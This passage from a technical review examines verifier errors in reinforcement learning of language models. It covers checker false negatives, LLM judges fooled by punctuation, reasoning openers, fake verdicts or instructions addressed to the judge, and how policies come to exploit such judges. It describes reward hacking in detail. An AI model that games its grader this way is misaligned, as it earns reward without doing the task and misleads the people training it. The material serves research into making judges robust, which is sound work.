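| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +2.89 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +1.89 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With true rewards, each of the three correct rollouts gets about +1.29. If the checker wrongly rejects one, that rollout gets −0.58, the same as a wrong answer, and the other two get +1.73. Their larger reward partly offsets the error, so the total for the three correct rollouts falls by only a quarter and training still favours correct solutions. If the checker rejects all three, every reward in the group is 0 and the policy learns nothing from a problem it solved three times.

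If the errors were independent, a checker that rejects 7 per cent of correct answers would reject all three in only about one in 3,000 such groups. But rollouts on the same problem share a reference answer. If the reference is a full sentence and the checker compares strings, it will probably reject every short answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures across eight rollouts of the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain some of that.

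### How many groups training loses

Xu and colleagues measured these losses while training two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 5,000 difficult questions from Big-Math. The rule-based Prime Verifier supplied the rewards. They then had language models regrade every rollout, but did not use the new verdicts for training. On average, Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected about 20 per cent of all rollouts at each step. If half the rollouts at a step were correct, that would mean it rejected about two in five of the correct ones.

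The researchers also calculated prompt efficiency, the share of problems in a batch whose rollouts don't all get the same reward:

$$\eta_k = 1 - P_k(\text{all rejected}) - P_k(\text{all accepted})$$

Here $k$ is the training step, and each $P_k$ is a share of the problems in that step's batch. Only the problems counted in $\eta_k$ give GRPO a learning signal. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout on 50 per cent of the problems, while the language models did so on only 35 per cent. The policy had therefore solved 65 per cent of the problems at least once, and Prime Verifier rejected every correct rollout on nearly a quarter of those. The gap in prompt efficiency narrowed later in training.

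Prompt efficiency understates the damage because it counts some misleading groups as useful. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and the checker rejects one, the group counts towards $\eta_k$, but it can only teach the policy to avoid one way of writing the answer.

These losses are probably larger than they would be on ordinary data. Across all of Big-Math, about 9 per cent of a different model's responses were false negatives, less than half the rate in these training runs. Xu and colleagues chose questions that a strong reasoning model seemed to get wrong three times out of four. If Prime Verifier graded that model's answers, the selection favoured questions on which the checker wrongly rejects correct answers.

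By the end of training, 46.7 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced at least one false negative. Xu and colleagues suggest the share rises because the policy explores more answer formats. But the share is cumulative, so it would rise even if the policy's formats never changed.

### A theorem about smaller steps

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that false negatives slow training. They measure the size of a training step by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

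$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy after step $k$. According to the theorem, $D_k$ is larger at every step for a policy trained on true rewards than for one trained with false negatives. The theorem assumes that the success rate of the policy trained on true rewards rises at every step but never doubles in a single step. The proof also assumes that this policy always has a higher success rate than the other one.

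In the proof, $D_k$ is a function of the success rate $b$ before a step and the success rate $a$ after it. The argument is that $D_k$ shrinks as both rates fall by the same amount, from those of the policy with true rewards to those of the other policy. This argument has two faults in the May 2025 version.

First, lowering both rates by the same amount gives the right result only if the gap between the two policies is the same before and after the step. In that case both success rates are rising equally fast, and the false negatives aren't slowing the rise.

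The second is an algebraic error. One part of $D_k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{b(1-b)}+\varepsilon}$$

and the proof needs this part to shrink as $a$ and $b$ fall together. The numerator stays the same. When $b$ is below one half, the denominator gets smaller, so the fraction grows. It is about 0.22 for rates of 0.30 and 0.40, and about 0.28 for rates of 0.15 and 0.25. The rest of $D_k$ might shrink enough to compensate, but the argument for that part leaves out two second derivatives. The theorem therefore remains unproven for problems that the policy solves less than half the time, which are the ones where false negatives should matter most.

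A larger step is also not necessarily better. When all the rollouts in a group are correct, there should be no step, but a single false negative causes a harmful one. The number of lost groups is much better evidence than step size that false negatives slow learning.

### Policies that learn the checker's notation

When a checker accepts some correct rollouts and rejects others, the policy can learn which notation is rewarded. If two rollouts give the answer as 1/2 and a third gives it as 50%, a checker without a rule for percentages rejects the third, and training makes 1/2 more likely and 50% less likely. After enough updates the policy may stop writing percentages, which eliminates those false negatives without any change to the checker.

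Gupta and Joshi describe two policies that changed how they answered to satisfy a checker. One learned to append a box to its response so that Math-Verify would accept it, which is harmless and probably what the developers wanted. The other began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. That would make the model useless to most people who asked it questions in English, even though its mathematics was still correct.

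The policy can adapt only if the checker accepts at least one rollout in the group. When the reference is a sentence that no short answer matches, every rollout fails, so training can't favour one notation over another. This may be why Xu and colleagues still found about 20 per cent false negatives late in training. However, the policy could still have adapted somewhat while this rate stayed constant. If the share of correct rollouts rose from 40 to 60 per cent while false negatives stayed at 20 per cent of all rollouts, the checker's recall would have risen from 50 to 67 per cent.

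A policy trained with a rule-based checker learns to write answers that the checker accepts, so it may score higher on a benchmark graded by that checker than an equally capable policy trained without it.

### Training with a judge behind the rules

The direct way to measure how much false negatives hurt training is to recover them with a judge and train again. Huang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets. On each dataset, one run used Math-Verify alone, and another added a judge that rechecked every answer Math-Verify rejected. The judge was the prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for DeepScaleR and General-Verifier for the other two datasets.

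| Training data | Before training | Math-Verify alone | With a judge | Gain from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 2.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 3.6 |

The first two rows give the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The third gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In mathematics, training with Math-Verify alone produced most of the improvement, and adding the judge increased that gain by about a sixth on DeepScaleR and about a ninth on Skywork-OR1. In general science, where Math-Verify misses more than half of the correct answers, adding the judge increased the gain by nearly three quarters. The gap on DeepScaleR didn't close with longer training, so the false negatives there seem to have both slowed improvement and lowered the final score.

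The averages combine uneven results across benchmarks. On DeepScaleR, the judge's largest gain was 5.1 points on AIME 2024, and the smallest was 0.3 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. On Skywork-OR1, the score on OlympiadBench rose by 4.0 points, but the score on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, fell by 3.3.

A gain of two or three points is also close to what chance could produce. Each run is scored at its best checkpoint (saved copy of the model), which favours runs whose scores fluctuate more, and the published tables don't report the spread across random seeds. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the 3.6-point gain amounts to seven more correct answers, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. However, all three differences are in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

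Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their verifier TinyV behind Prime Verifier. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Policy and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
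| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The average gains, 2.6 and 2.8 points, are close to those of Huang and colleagues. But most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, whose answers are hard to grade. For Qwen2.5-7B, the other three benchmarks rose by an average of only 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B they rose by 1.6 points, mostly because of AMC, where the difference in scores works out to four questions out of 83.

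Xu and colleagues trained on questions selected because they produced false negatives, which favours TinyV because it had more answers to recover than it would in a typical dataset. But they graded MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench with Prime Verifier, which may favour the policy trained with that checker if it had learned the checker's notation. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, so notation should matter less there.

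The choice of training questions mattered too. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR with Prime Verifier, and it scored 53.0 per cent on HardVerify-Math. Switching to the Big-Math questions raised the score by 5.6 points without a judge, and adding TinyV raised it by another 10.0. Training only on answers that are easy to check may therefore leave a model weaker on other problems, even if the checker is accurate.

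### Why better checkers bring small gains

xVerify was nearly 10 points more accurate than Math-Verify on the mathematical part of its own test set. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points over Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. Among the DeepScaleR answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, General-Verifier recognised 80 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 50 per cent for the prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The policy trained with General-Verifier scored 57.0, slightly below the 57.3 of the policy trained with the weaker judge.

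One reason is that the rules already accept most correct answers in ordinary mathematical data. Math-Verify's recall on DeepScaleR is about 0.94, and adding the prompted judge raises it to 0.97. A difference of 30 percentage points on the correct answers that the rules reject therefore changes recall on all correct answers by only about two points. The difference in training may be even smaller, because these recall figures come from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers, and Math-Verify has higher recall on weaker models' answers.

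GRPO can also work when the checker wrongly rejects only some of the correct rollouts. In the group of eight, wrongly rejecting one of three correct rollouts leaves three quarters of the total advantage and doesn't change its direction. The policy may still learn the same method from the two accepted rollouts. The training signal is lost completely only when the checker rejects every correct rollout, so a judge helps most on problems where the rules never accept a correct answer.

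The benchmarks may also fail to test what a judge helps the policy learn. AIME answers are integers, and most answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, are plain numbers. Training on more problems whose answers are formulas, sets or words will improve scores on these benchmarks only if the skills carry over. TinyV's gain is concentrated in HardVerify-Math, which fits this explanation.

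A judge also accepts some wrong answers, which offsets part of its benefit. With R1-Distill-Verifier, one of Huang and colleagues' judges, the DeepScaleR average reached only 55.6 because the policy learned to exploit the judge.

Recall alone doesn't predict the size of the benchmark gain. General-Verifier raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98 on Skywork-OR1, three times the increase on DeepScaleR, but benchmark scores rose slightly less. With one run per setting, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the data, the judge or chance.

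It is also unclear how well these results apply outside the Qwen family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve on older benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, which could make a checker's accuracy look less important than it is.

### When the answers are mathematical objects

The choice of checker matters much more when answers are complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studies problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The researchers, most of them at Meta, created the Principia Collection, a training set of about 249,000 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics.

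The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems, starting from 9,573 topics in two subject classifications. It solved each problem eight times and compared every pair of answers to find a majority. Some of these comparisons contradicted one another, so a program corrected the ones that were inconsistent with the rest. The researchers kept a problem only if at least five answers agreed, and used the majority answer as the reference.

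Rule-based checkers handle such answers poorly. Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of $-4n\mathrm{i}$ and $-4in$, which are equal, but the symbolic software failed to match them because of the symbol order and the upright i. In another example, the reference and the answer are the same infinite product, but one uses the index $n$ and the other $m$.

To compare checkers, the researchers collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed. Each had accepted 100 answers that the other rejected. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which the two labels matched.

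| Checker | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 6.0% |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 92.3% |
| o3, prompted | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 95.2% |

Math-Verify's 6 per cent is a poor measure of its overall accuracy, because the set includes only answers on which it and o3 disagreed, with exactly one of them right each time. More surprisingly, the precision and recall figures imply that Math-Verify accepted 88 of the 93 wrong answers in the set. Its near-perfect precision on ordinary answers may therefore not extend to complicated objects, although a set selected this way cannot show how often it accepts wrong answers in general.

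Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base six times, using each of three checkers on each of two datasets. The scores are averages over eight test sets, which cover mathematical objects, multiple-choice questions and AIME's numerical answers. The untrained model scored 13.3.

| Checker used as the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
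| General-Verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

Replacing Math-Verify with GPT-OSS-120B added only 1.8 points in training on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions. Nearly half of that gain came from one test set, RealMath, whose answers are mathematical objects. The same replacement added 15.5 points in training on the Principia Collection.

False negatives probably don't explain all of that difference. If Math-Verify's only errors had been rejections of correct answers, the policy should have learned slowly and stayed near its starting point. Instead, its AIME 2024 score fell from 12.5 to 5.5 per cent during training on the Principia Collection. False positives on complicated answers could have caused the fall by rewarding bad solutions. With General-Verifier as the reward, the AIME 2024 score dropped to 0.4 per cent. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude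 that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training, but the score would also collapse if the policy had learned to exploit General-Verifier's false positives.

GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage in this comparison because it had written the problems and reference answers, so its conventions about notation and equivalence shaped the references. This can't explain the whole result, since the policy also improved on AIME, whose problems and answers come from people. But the experiment doesn't show how well another accurate judge would have done. Testing the prompted Qwen3-4B would have been informative, because it is much smaller and agreed with people almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B did.

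### Judges that make training worse

An inaccurate judge can leave a policy worse than it was before training. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of Yan and colleagues' training experiment, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. The summary gives no result for judges between those values, so the accuracy needed to improve the policy could lie anywhere in that range, and it would probably differ for other policies and datasets.

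The harm is larger than the judges' accuracy would lead us to expect. VerifyBench contains equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so a judge that is right 81 per cent of the time accepts correct answers much more often than wrong ones. If its errors were random, training with it should still improve the policy, but more slowly. The weak judges' errors therefore probably followed patterns that the policy could learn to produce.

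## Empty and superficial outputs that judges accept

Some judges that grade ordinary answers well also accept outputs that contain no answer to compare with the reference, such as a lone punctuation mark, a blank space or a phrase that only announces a solution. A policy can produce these outputs without doing any mathematics, so training can easily reinforce them.

The failure is simple to measure, because every acceptance is a mistake and nobody has to label the outputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, who are not the group behind AutoVerifier, kept one output $o$ fixed and gave it to a judge as the response to each of $N$ problems. The false positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it:

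$$\text{FPR}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[J(x_i, y_{\text{ref},i}, o) = \text{yes}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the judge's verdict on question $x_i$ with reference answer $y_{\text{ref},i}$.

### Ten outputs and twelve judges

Four of the ten outputs were punctuation marks or a blank space. The other six were reasoning openers, which are words or short phrases that introduce a solution but contain none of it. The roughly 18,000 problems came from three mathematical datasets and two that cover many subjects, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning.

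Seven of the judges were general-purpose models, which all received the same prompt. It contained the question, the response and the reference, with instructions to answer only yes or no, and to answer no if the solution was unclear or incomplete. The five trained verifiers used their own prompts. The table gives average acceptance rates in per cent, leaving out two verifiers that the researchers built.

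| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five datasets | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge (trained) | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
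| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (trained) | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Su and colleagues' verifier (trained) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

When a judge supplies rewards, the last column matters more than the averages, because a policy needs only one output that the judge accepts. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted one opener on 87 per cent of the problems and a blank space on half of them, but it accepted six of the ten outputs on at most 0.1 per cent of the problems each.

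Small wording changes can have large effects on acceptance. Putting one short word in front of an opener cut GPT-4o's acceptance on GSM8K from 40.1 to 7.6 per cent. But other variants worked about as well as the originals, and six new ones averaged 26.3 per cent acceptance there. A developer who blocks a list of known phrases will therefore miss others.

GPT-4o's rates also matter because researchers often treat its verdicts as ground truth. The tests that found it agrees closely with people mostly used responses that contain an answer, so they are weak evidence of how it labels responses without one.

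### Larger judges are not reliably safer

Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty outputs, but it judged ordinary responses poorly, with a kappa of only 0.10 for agreement with GPT-4o. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

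Accuracy on the ordinary answers in Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, however, rose with each increase in model size, from 55 per cent for the smallest model to 94 per cent for the largest. A developer choosing by benchmark accuracy would pick Qwen2.5-72B over Qwen2.5-7B and get a judge that accepts empty outputs about five times as often. VerifyBench doesn't test for this, because its items are real attempts at a problem.

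The researchers suggest a different cause for each range of sizes. The smallest model may compare only surface text and reject anything different. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters may detect loose similarities without being able to check them, while those of 7 and 14 billion can compare answers properly. The largest may solve the problem and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. Zhao and colleagues saw Claude 4 do this occasionally. A judge that does this accepts any output, provided it can solve the problem.

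### Do judges solve the problem instead?

If they do, acceptance should be high on easy problems and low on hard ones, especially when the judge can reason before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues' test of written reasoning can be used to check this, although they don't use it that way. They prompted four judges to reason before the verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. The table gives average acceptance rates in per cent, first for the direct verdict and then with reasoning.

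| Judge | GSM8K (easy) | MATH | AIME (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

With reasoning, all four judges accept most often on GSM8K and least often on AIME, as the explanation predicts. Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rates also resemble its success rates at solving the problems. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the base model solved 88.2 per cent of GSM8K, 64.6 per cent of MATH-500 and 0.3 per cent of AIME 2024. The judge was the instruction-tuned version, so the resemblance is only suggestive, but it would explain why reasoning made that judge so much worse on easy problems.

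The Llama models' direct verdicts are hard to explain by the judge solving the problem itself. Llama-3-70B accepted such outputs slightly more often on AIME than on GSM8K, and it can hardly have solved a hard competition problem before writing a word. Those acceptances may come from a tendency to answer yes when nothing in the response contradicts the reference.

### Removing the question from the prompt

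Zhao and colleagues removed the question and gave two judges only the response and the reference, so that the judges couldn't solve the problem themselves. The table shows how the average acceptance rate changed.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 0.0 | 12.8 → 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 2.8 | 22.1 → 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 4.9 | 9.0 → 0.2 |
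| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 50.1 | 15.2 → 2.3 |

Leaving the question out nearly eliminated the failure for the larger judge in mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues recommend doing so there. On NaturalReasoning, however, the larger judge still accepted half of the outputs without seeing the question, so solving the problem can't explain those acceptances. Long reference answers aren't enough to explain them either, because the other general dataset also contains long answers and its acceptance rate fell to 4.9 per cent.

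Leaving out the question does not fully solve the problem, even in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B still accepted one opener on 22.2 per cent of MATH problems. Both judges belong to the same model family, so the result may not hold for the Llama models, whose errors seem to have a different cause.

The larger drawback of leaving out the question is that a judge often needs it to interpret an answer. Zhao and colleagues warn about this for general reasoning, but it also applies to mathematics, where a judge may need the question to know whether a polynomial had to be factored. They measured how often the two judges accepted empty outputs when the question was left out, but not how many ordinary answers the judges then misjudged. Leaving the question out may be reasonable for a dataset of integer answers, but for answers that are expressions, sets or words, it removes much of a judge's advantage over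 a rule-based checker.

### Thirteen kinds of output

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of outputs on 471 problems from DeepScaleR. They used thirteen kinds of output, including single symbols, random characters, bare claims to be correct, imitations of a verdict and instructions addressed to the judge. For each problem they drew one example of each kind at random, which gives 6,123 test cases per judge. The table shows acceptance rates in per cent for ten of their sixteen judges.

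| Judge | Average over 13 kinds | Highest rate for one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.8 | 61.6 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (trained) | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0 | 37.8 |
| General-Verifier (trained) | 7.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| xVerify-3B (trained) | 0.4 | 1.1 |
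| xVerify-0.5B (trained) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The highest acceptance rate, 77.9 per cent, was for outputs that state they are correct and then begin an explanation without giving an answer. Models specialised in mathematics did worse than general models of the same size. Larger general models were mostly safer, but Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6 per cent of the unsupported explanations, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted none.

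Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2 per cent of the outputs in Huang and colleagues' probe and 66.8 per cent in Zhao and colleagues' test. The outputs differed, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues did not show untrained judges the question and told them to reject nonsensical answers. If they kept that prompt for this probe, the low rate agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results on mathematics without the question. An acceptance rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

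The same difference in prompts complicates the result for R1-Distill-Verifier, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It was more accurate than its base model on real answers but accepted eleven of the thirteen kinds of empty or superficial output more often. For imitations of system instructions, acceptance rose from 1.7 to 32.5 per cent. Fine-tuning may have caused this, since the training examples were graded attempts by a strong model and probably included little nonsense. But unlike the base model's prompt, the trained verifier's prompt contained the question and lacked the instruction to reject nonsense. Nobody has reported both models' rates with the same prompt, so how much of the increase comes from training is unknown.

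### A judge released in 2026

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven open judges on the same 471 problems. They added reasoning openers as a fourteenth kind of output and used one fixed output for each kind except gibberish, for which they used fresh random strings. The acceptance rate for a single output differed from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points, so an average can hide a severe weakness. For example, Qwen2.5-7B accepted symbols at an average rate of only 8.3 per cent in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it accepted one symbol tested by Lyu and colleagues on 69 per cent of problems.

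One of the seven judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was released in 2026 and accepted essentially only one of the outputs. A test with only a few outputs could easily have missed this weakness, so even a recent model needs a broad test before it supplies rewards. The acceptance rate for xVerify-0.5B stayed at 0.4 per cent or below. None of the three studies tested a proprietary model released in 2026, so the rates for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 are a poor guide to current flagship models.

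These tests also use outputs that people chose in advance, and other outputs may fool the judges more often. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which text selected to fool each judge pushed acceptance above 90 per cent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this as an upper bound. With more realistic additions, acceptance reached 27.5 to 58 per cent for judges built from Llama models and at most 23 per cent for those built from Qwen and Gemma.

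### Why is xVerify so much harder to fool?

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between xVerify, which gives a direct verdict, and the generative verifiers. First, superficial text can steer the reasoning that a generative verifier writes, while a discriminative verifier writes no reasoning. Second, a model trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers should learn to ignore irrelevant features of the text, whereas a model trained to produce whole explanations may learn misleading associations with style.

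Two judgments by R1-Distill-Verifier give mixed support to the steering explanation. In one, the reference is 0.3 and the output is a single bracket. The error arises in the verifier's written reasoning, which describes the output as a set containing 0.3 and concludes that the set and the number are equivalent. In the other, the output is a long string of random characters. The reasoning only copies the string, and the verifier then declares it equivalent to 2,039,191 without any argument that the string could have steered.

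Zhao and colleagues' results show that asking for a direct verdict doesn't reliably prevent judges from accepting these outputs. Their general-purpose judges wrote only yes or no, and Llama-3-70B still accepted 80.6 per cent of the outputs. Omni-Judge accepted 14.3 per cent, and its justification can't have misled it because it gives the verdict first. Adding reasoning also lowered acceptance in several cases, with the largest drop for Llama-3-8B on AIME. Steering may contribute to the failure, but it can't be the main cause for every judge.

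The training explanation has more support. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give direct verdicts, and the resulting verifier accepted an average of 1.1 per cent of empty outputs, against 12.6 per cent for the untrained model, even though its training included no examples designed to teach it to reject them. However, the two models were given different prompts, and the training data could matter as much as the objective. Su and colleagues' data came from a base model's responses, which probably included some with no usable answer. xVerify also learned from whole responses, under instructions to reject unclear ones. Either verifier may have learned to reject empty outputs by seeing similar ones labelled incorrect.

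A fair test would train one base model twice on the same labelled answers, once with written reasoning and once without, and then probe both versions with the same prompt. None of the three studies did this. Two groups separately measured xVerify's robustness, so it is well established, but other discriminative verifiers may not share it.

### Training on truncated responses

Zhao and colleagues' repair adds examples of the failure to a verifier's training data:

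1. They started from the 160,000 graded responses that Su and colleagues had released.
2. They sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task or announces a plan.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences incorrect and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the combined data.

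They call the resulting models Master-RM. The added data contained none of the ten test outputs. Su and colleagues' verifier is a good control because it was trained from the same base model as Master-RM-7B, on the same data without the truncated responses. The first three columns of figures give the average acceptance rate for the ten outputs, and the last two give accuracy on ordinary responses, all in per cent.

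| Judge | Three mathematical datasets | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 12.9 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 89.1 | 80.2 |
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 94.5 | 84.4 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 95.2 | 86.8 |

The truncated responses made almost no difference in mathematics because ordinary training had already removed the failure: the control accepted any given output on at most 0.3 per cent of problems. They helped on NaturalReasoning, where they cut average acceptance from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent and the highest rate from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent. The larger Master-RM was less robust on NaturalReasoning than the smaller one.

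There is little sign that adding 20,000 examples, all labelled incorrect, made the verifier reject too much. Master-RM-7B lost half a point on VerifyBench, about 11 of 2,000 items, and gained two points on the hard set, about 19 of 1,000. Greater strictness alone would raise accuracy on the hard set, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because macro F1, which weights correct and wrong responses equally, also rose there, from 78.4 to 81.0. Agreement with human labels on 500 responses was almost unchanged, with a kappa of 0.90 against 0.91 for the control.

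The repair covers a narrow range of outputs. The truncated first sentences it uses closely resemble the reasoning openers in the test, although the improvement extended to punctuation. Zhao and colleagues leave phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, to future work. They also did not test imitation verdicts or instructions addressed to the judge, which fooled several of Huang and colleagues' judges. Gupta and Joshi add that every test of the repair used fixed outputs, so it is unknown whether a policy trained against Master-RM would find other outputs that Master-RM accepts.

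## Training against a judge that can be fooled

A judge's weakness matters in training only if the policy produces an output that the judge wrongly accepts. Such outputs may be very rare at first, but each training step samples thousands of rollouts.

### How a rare false positive grows

If the judge rejects seven wrong answers in a group of eight rollouts but accepts the eighth, which leaves the answer box empty, the empty output gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38.

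Huang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems at every step, or 8,192 rollouts per step. If a policy left the answer box empty once in 10,000 rollouts and the judge accepted 30 per cent of empty boxes, the judge would wrongly accept about 110 of them over 450 steps. All 110 would reinforce the same few tokens, because an empty box is the same for every problem, while correct answers differ.

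The judge will also reject some empty boxes, and the penalty for a rejection depends on the other rollouts in the group. The last column of the table gives the acceptance rate above which an empty box has a positive advantage on average.

| Correct rollouts among the other seven | Advantage if the judge accepts the empty box | Advantage if the judge rejects it | Acceptance rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
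| 0 | +2.65 | 0 | any rate above 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 | 18% |
| 4 | +0.77 | −1.00 | 56% |
| 6 | +0.38 | −1.73 | 82% |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | none is enough |

A dataset with many problems that the policy never solves makes exploitation easier, because the policy loses no reward by submitting an empty box on them. On problems it always solves, an empty box can only reduce its reward.

As empty boxes become more common, their combined advantage rises and then falls to zero. If the judge accepts every empty box and the other rollouts are wrong, one empty box in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, four have a combined advantage of 4.00, and eight have zero because all the rewards are equal. Empty boxes should therefore spread slowly at first, then quickly. Once every rollout has one, GRPO has no signal that would reverse the habit.

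Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this growth for a whole policy. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, so the policy's probability of reward is $p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ that of a false positive. In their simplest example, the policy chooses among one correct response, one false positive and one rejected response, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward:

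$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p_G-p_H)(p_H-p_G)$$

When the judge accepts both a correct answer and a false positive, training favors whichever one the policy already produces more often, even though both earn the same reward. If the policy produces the false positive more often, training widens the gap.

In a neural network the responses share parameters, which adds a second effect. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, false positives and rejected answers, and let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that $q$ grows exactly when

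$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

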